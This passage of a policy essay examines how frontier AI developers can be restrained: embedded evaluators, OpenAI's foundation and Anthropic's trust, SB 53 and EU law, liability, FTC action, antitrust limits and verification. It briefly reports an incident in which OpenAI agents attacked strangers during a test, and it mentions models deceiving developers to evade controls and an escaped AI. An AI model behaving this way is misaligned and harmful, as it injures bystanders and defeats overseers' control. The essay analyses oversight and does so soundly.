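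Transluce has six weeks for its pilot assessment at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This limit on publication is a serious gap, because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model.

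OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on December 4 that Apollo considered its access too narrow for a credible assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

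### How far the bank comparison goes

Anthropic likens METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. METR's staff have similar access but lack the examiners' authority. American bank examiners work for the government, which can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR can do none of this, and Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

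Gyges also doubts that METR, with about 35 employees, can keep track of a company with thousands. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. Paying an evaluator outright creates a different problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support such evaluators.

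METR has one advantage over bank examiners: it can publish its findings, while they usually have to keep theirs about a particular bank confidential. Examiners also don't always use their legal authority. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough.

An evaluator therefore makes a breach easier to detect but adds no penalty beyond bad publicity. If Anthropic removed METR, everyone would notice. OpenAI can end its arrangements more easily, because its pilots with Apollo and Transluce both expire on their own. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. If that assessment never happens, there may be no single decision for the public to object to.

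### Trusts and foundations

Evaluators can only report what executives decide. Another approach is to give power over the executives to people who don't profit from their decisions.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust holds a special class of shares that would in time let it elect a majority of the board. It also gets advance notice of some major decisions. The trust can't order a pause itself. It can choose directors who might order one and replace them if they don't, but this is a slow way to stop a training run that is almost finished.

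According to the same 2023 description, a large enough majority of the other shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Those shareholders would lose money in a long pause. Outsiders would probably learn of such a vote now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, but the vote would break no rule, so there would be no penalty. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the trust did not stop it. The trustees may have agreed with the decision, but in that case the trust does not protect a restraint that they and the executives both find impractical.

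OpenAI's foundation has more direct powers on paper. Since the restructuring of October 2025, this non-profit has owned about a quarter of the business and can appoint and remove all the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these terms before they allowed the restructuring, so officials outside the company have some standing to object if OpenAI ignores the terms.

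The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, including whatever OpenAI keeps out of the public version. It should therefore know more than any outsider and have the power to act on what it knows. The weakness is that almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company it controls when the restructuring took effect. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, so a long halt would shrink the money it has to give away. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors also showed that they could undo a decision the board had the legal right to make.

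### Laws about published frameworks

A law can bind a company's owners as well as its managers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, or punish safety staff who report a serious danger. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's law, also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess developers.

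| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to apply | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
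| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

SB 53 lets a company loosen its safety restraints as long as it publicly explains why. The company writes its own framework and chooses which promises to include in that binding document. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so the duty to follow the published framework does not cover promises that appear only in the scaling policy.

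Vague wording in a company's safety framework gives it more room to avoid safeguards. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. If a company can win such an argument, it has a reason to keep its framework ambiguous.

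The law also defines a serious incident narrowly, and most of its categories require a death or an injury. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit the remaining category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe.

The EU's Code of Practice requires more of developers that sign its safety chapter. They decide in advance which risks are unacceptable, and agree not to go ahead with a model until they have reduced its risks to an acceptable level. They also send their safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, so someone outside the company can compare the two. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's underlying duties still apply to companies that don't sign. The Commission can restrict a model or take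 it off the European market.

The American fines are tiny compared with what a company could gain. A $1 million fine would not deter a developer that stood to make $900 million by skipping a promised delay. A European fine of 3% of yearly revenue might, since it would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Unlike a fixed fine, it also rises as the company grows. But if the company saw only an even chance of having to pay, the expected cost would be $750 million, and skipping the delay would still be profitable.

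These laws have little enforcement record so far. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, and the Commission could not fine these developers before August 2026. Governments can also weaken or delay AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI, without creating a federal law to replace the state ones. The Senate rejected this 99 to 1, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months.

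### Lawsuits and consumer protection

Liability does not depend on a developer's framework, because a court can ask whether the developer took reasonable care, whatever it had promised. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable.

The case could affect every developer if the court accepts that argument. After July 2026, no frontier company can plausibly claim it never imagined its agents attacking strangers during a test. A ruling against OpenAI would give all of them a financial reason to prevent such attacks. The warnings that OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June would be awkward for any developer to explain in court. But lawyers might respond by advising staff to put fewer concerns in writing.

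A company can't easily remove its liability, because judges apply it and only a legislature can grant immunity. Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. The company would ignore at least three-quarters of the expected harm. Liability also usually comes after somebody has been harmed. California's suit is unusual in that the attack did so little damage.

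The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act before any accident. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which lets it act against companies that break their public promises.

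A 2004 case shows how this could apply to a safety policy. The FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, of renting out customers' details after promising not to share them. The company had also changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. Oliver Habryka has made a similar complaint about Anthropic's scaling policy.

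But the FTC can act against a deceptive statement only if it matters to consumers' decisions, and few people chose Claude because Anthropic had promised to pause. A promise about how a model handles children's conversations would be much easier to enforce. The FTC also can seldom fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Gateway Learning gave up only $4,608, the amount it had earned from renting out the data. An order that binds a company for years can cost far more, because the FTC can fine the company for breaking the order. Companies can avoid these penalties by promising less, as Anthropic did in February for other reasons.

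The people who enforce a restraint can also misuse it. The president appoints the FTC's leaders, and a federal judge found in August that his administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. No public evidence shows that the FTC opened its inquiry for that reason. But a company that expects officials to use its published safety incidents against it will be tempted to publish less.

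### Agreements among rivals

Companies could also reduce what each would gain by breaking a restraint if they all accepted the same one. On September 29, 2026, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

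The companies have to hire auditors a month before anyone has to specify what the auditors should check. The commitments are also voluntary, so a signatory could leave or do the minimum without being fined, though it would risk displeasing the White House. The auditors might notice if a company did only the minimum, provided it had chosen good auditors and given them enough access.

A weak common standard can give a company an excuse to drop its own stronger promise. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its evaluator programme as a way of meeting the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly meets the Accord, but it doesn't meet the pledge.

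Rival developers that agree on tougher measures, such as slowing development, may break the law. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company can face fines of $100 million or more. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Under US antitrust law, a good motive is not much of a defence for rivals that agree not to compete. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Courts have good reasons to be this strict. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. Like AI developers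 who might agree to limit their systems, the carmakers were rivals that had agreed to hold back a technology, and people breathed dirtier air as a result.

Agreements to share safety research or admit auditors carry much less antitrust risk, since they don't limit what companies sell. The government can protect agreements that do limit sales by sponsoring them under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that join a voluntary agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The Pentagon threatened to use the same law against Anthropic in February. The simplest solution is a statute that slows every company down, because companies can obey it without agreeing on anything with their rivals.

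### Two proposals for a binding slowdown

Amodei's outline for such a statute has five principles. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, supports three outright and finds the other two inadequate.

| Amodei's principle | AI Futures Project's view |
|---|---|
| Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Supports it |
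| Government agencies, or testers they license, must test frontier models | Supports it |
| Every frontier developer admits evaluators with roughly employee-like access | Supports it |
| A much more capable model can't help improve later ones for 60 to 90 days | Supports the idea but wants a longer wait |
| Developers can't train or deploy models beyond certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match | Would rather cap the computing power that goes into AI research |

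Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or even its internal use, if it poses an unacceptable risk to the public. The procedure would have to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects people to dispute the government's decisions under any procedure, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature, but still prefers them to trusting companies to judge their own work. The power could be abused, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests, but a government that can only block models can't use that power to make a company remove its limits.

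According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that comply with it to still be open to lawsuits. This would make the restraints harder to remove, because Congress could repeal the federal minimum without affecting state laws or companies' liability. The position also goes against his company's interests, since an AI company might be expected to ask for immunity in return for accepting regulation.

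The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind. The group wants a deal with China because it expects alignment to take far longer than America's lead would allow.

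Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A smaller version of the same objection applies to his plan. Lifland's group expects a 60-to-90-day wait to cause a delay of up to five months. If America's lead were six months, a five-month delay would use up most of it. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and wants to protect it with tighter controls on chips. It is plausible that the lead is large enough for one short wait, but less so if an agency later lengthens the wait.

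The pause also gives China a reason to prolong the talks, since it can gain while American companies are stopped. The threat to resume is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if China believes that Washington would set a deadline and keep to it. China would have less reason to stall if the pause had a fixed end date and could be renewed only after China took a step that outsiders could check.

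Critics such as David Sacks worry that leading companies want rules that keep out competitors. Some of the proposals could do that. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and few start-ups could pay for anything similar. Exempting companies below a certain size, as SB 53 does with its $500 million threshold, would remove much of that burden. The waiting period restricts only companies with a significantly more capable model, which gives the others time to catch up. A law with both measures would not clearly favour the leaders, and who gained would depend on the details.

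### Checking safety without revealing capability

All of these agreements need some way to check that others are keeping them, but checking can be dangerous because it can reveal how close rivals are. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, teams take more risks when they know this. News such as METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier could make a competitor hurry.

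Inspectors can sometimes confirm that a party is keeping its word without learning much else. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. They did not need the plans of the missiles the factories were still allowed to make. An inspector at an AI developer could similarly confirm that monitoring software was running during every training run, or that test computers had no internet connection, without reporting how capable the model was.

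Rules that depend on a model's capability can't be checked so discreetly. If an inspector confirms that a company has begun a 60-day wait, every rival learns that the company has just trained a much better model. Rules that always apply reveal less, because compliance looks the same whether or not there has been a breakthrough. But a safeguard that is adequate for a weak model may be useless for a strong one, so somebody still has to know what the model can do. An official or a board committee could receive the full findings and publish only a verdict. The public would have to trust that verdict, much as readers of METR's redacted report do now.

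Checking on China would be harder still. Satellites can spot a large data centre and estimate its power supply, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Both a waiting period and a cap on research computing would therefore need inspectors, or tamper-proof monitoring equipment, inside Chinese data centres, and China would want the same access to American ones. Amodei notes that the White House has so far taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack by the other, but each would have to report its own failures.
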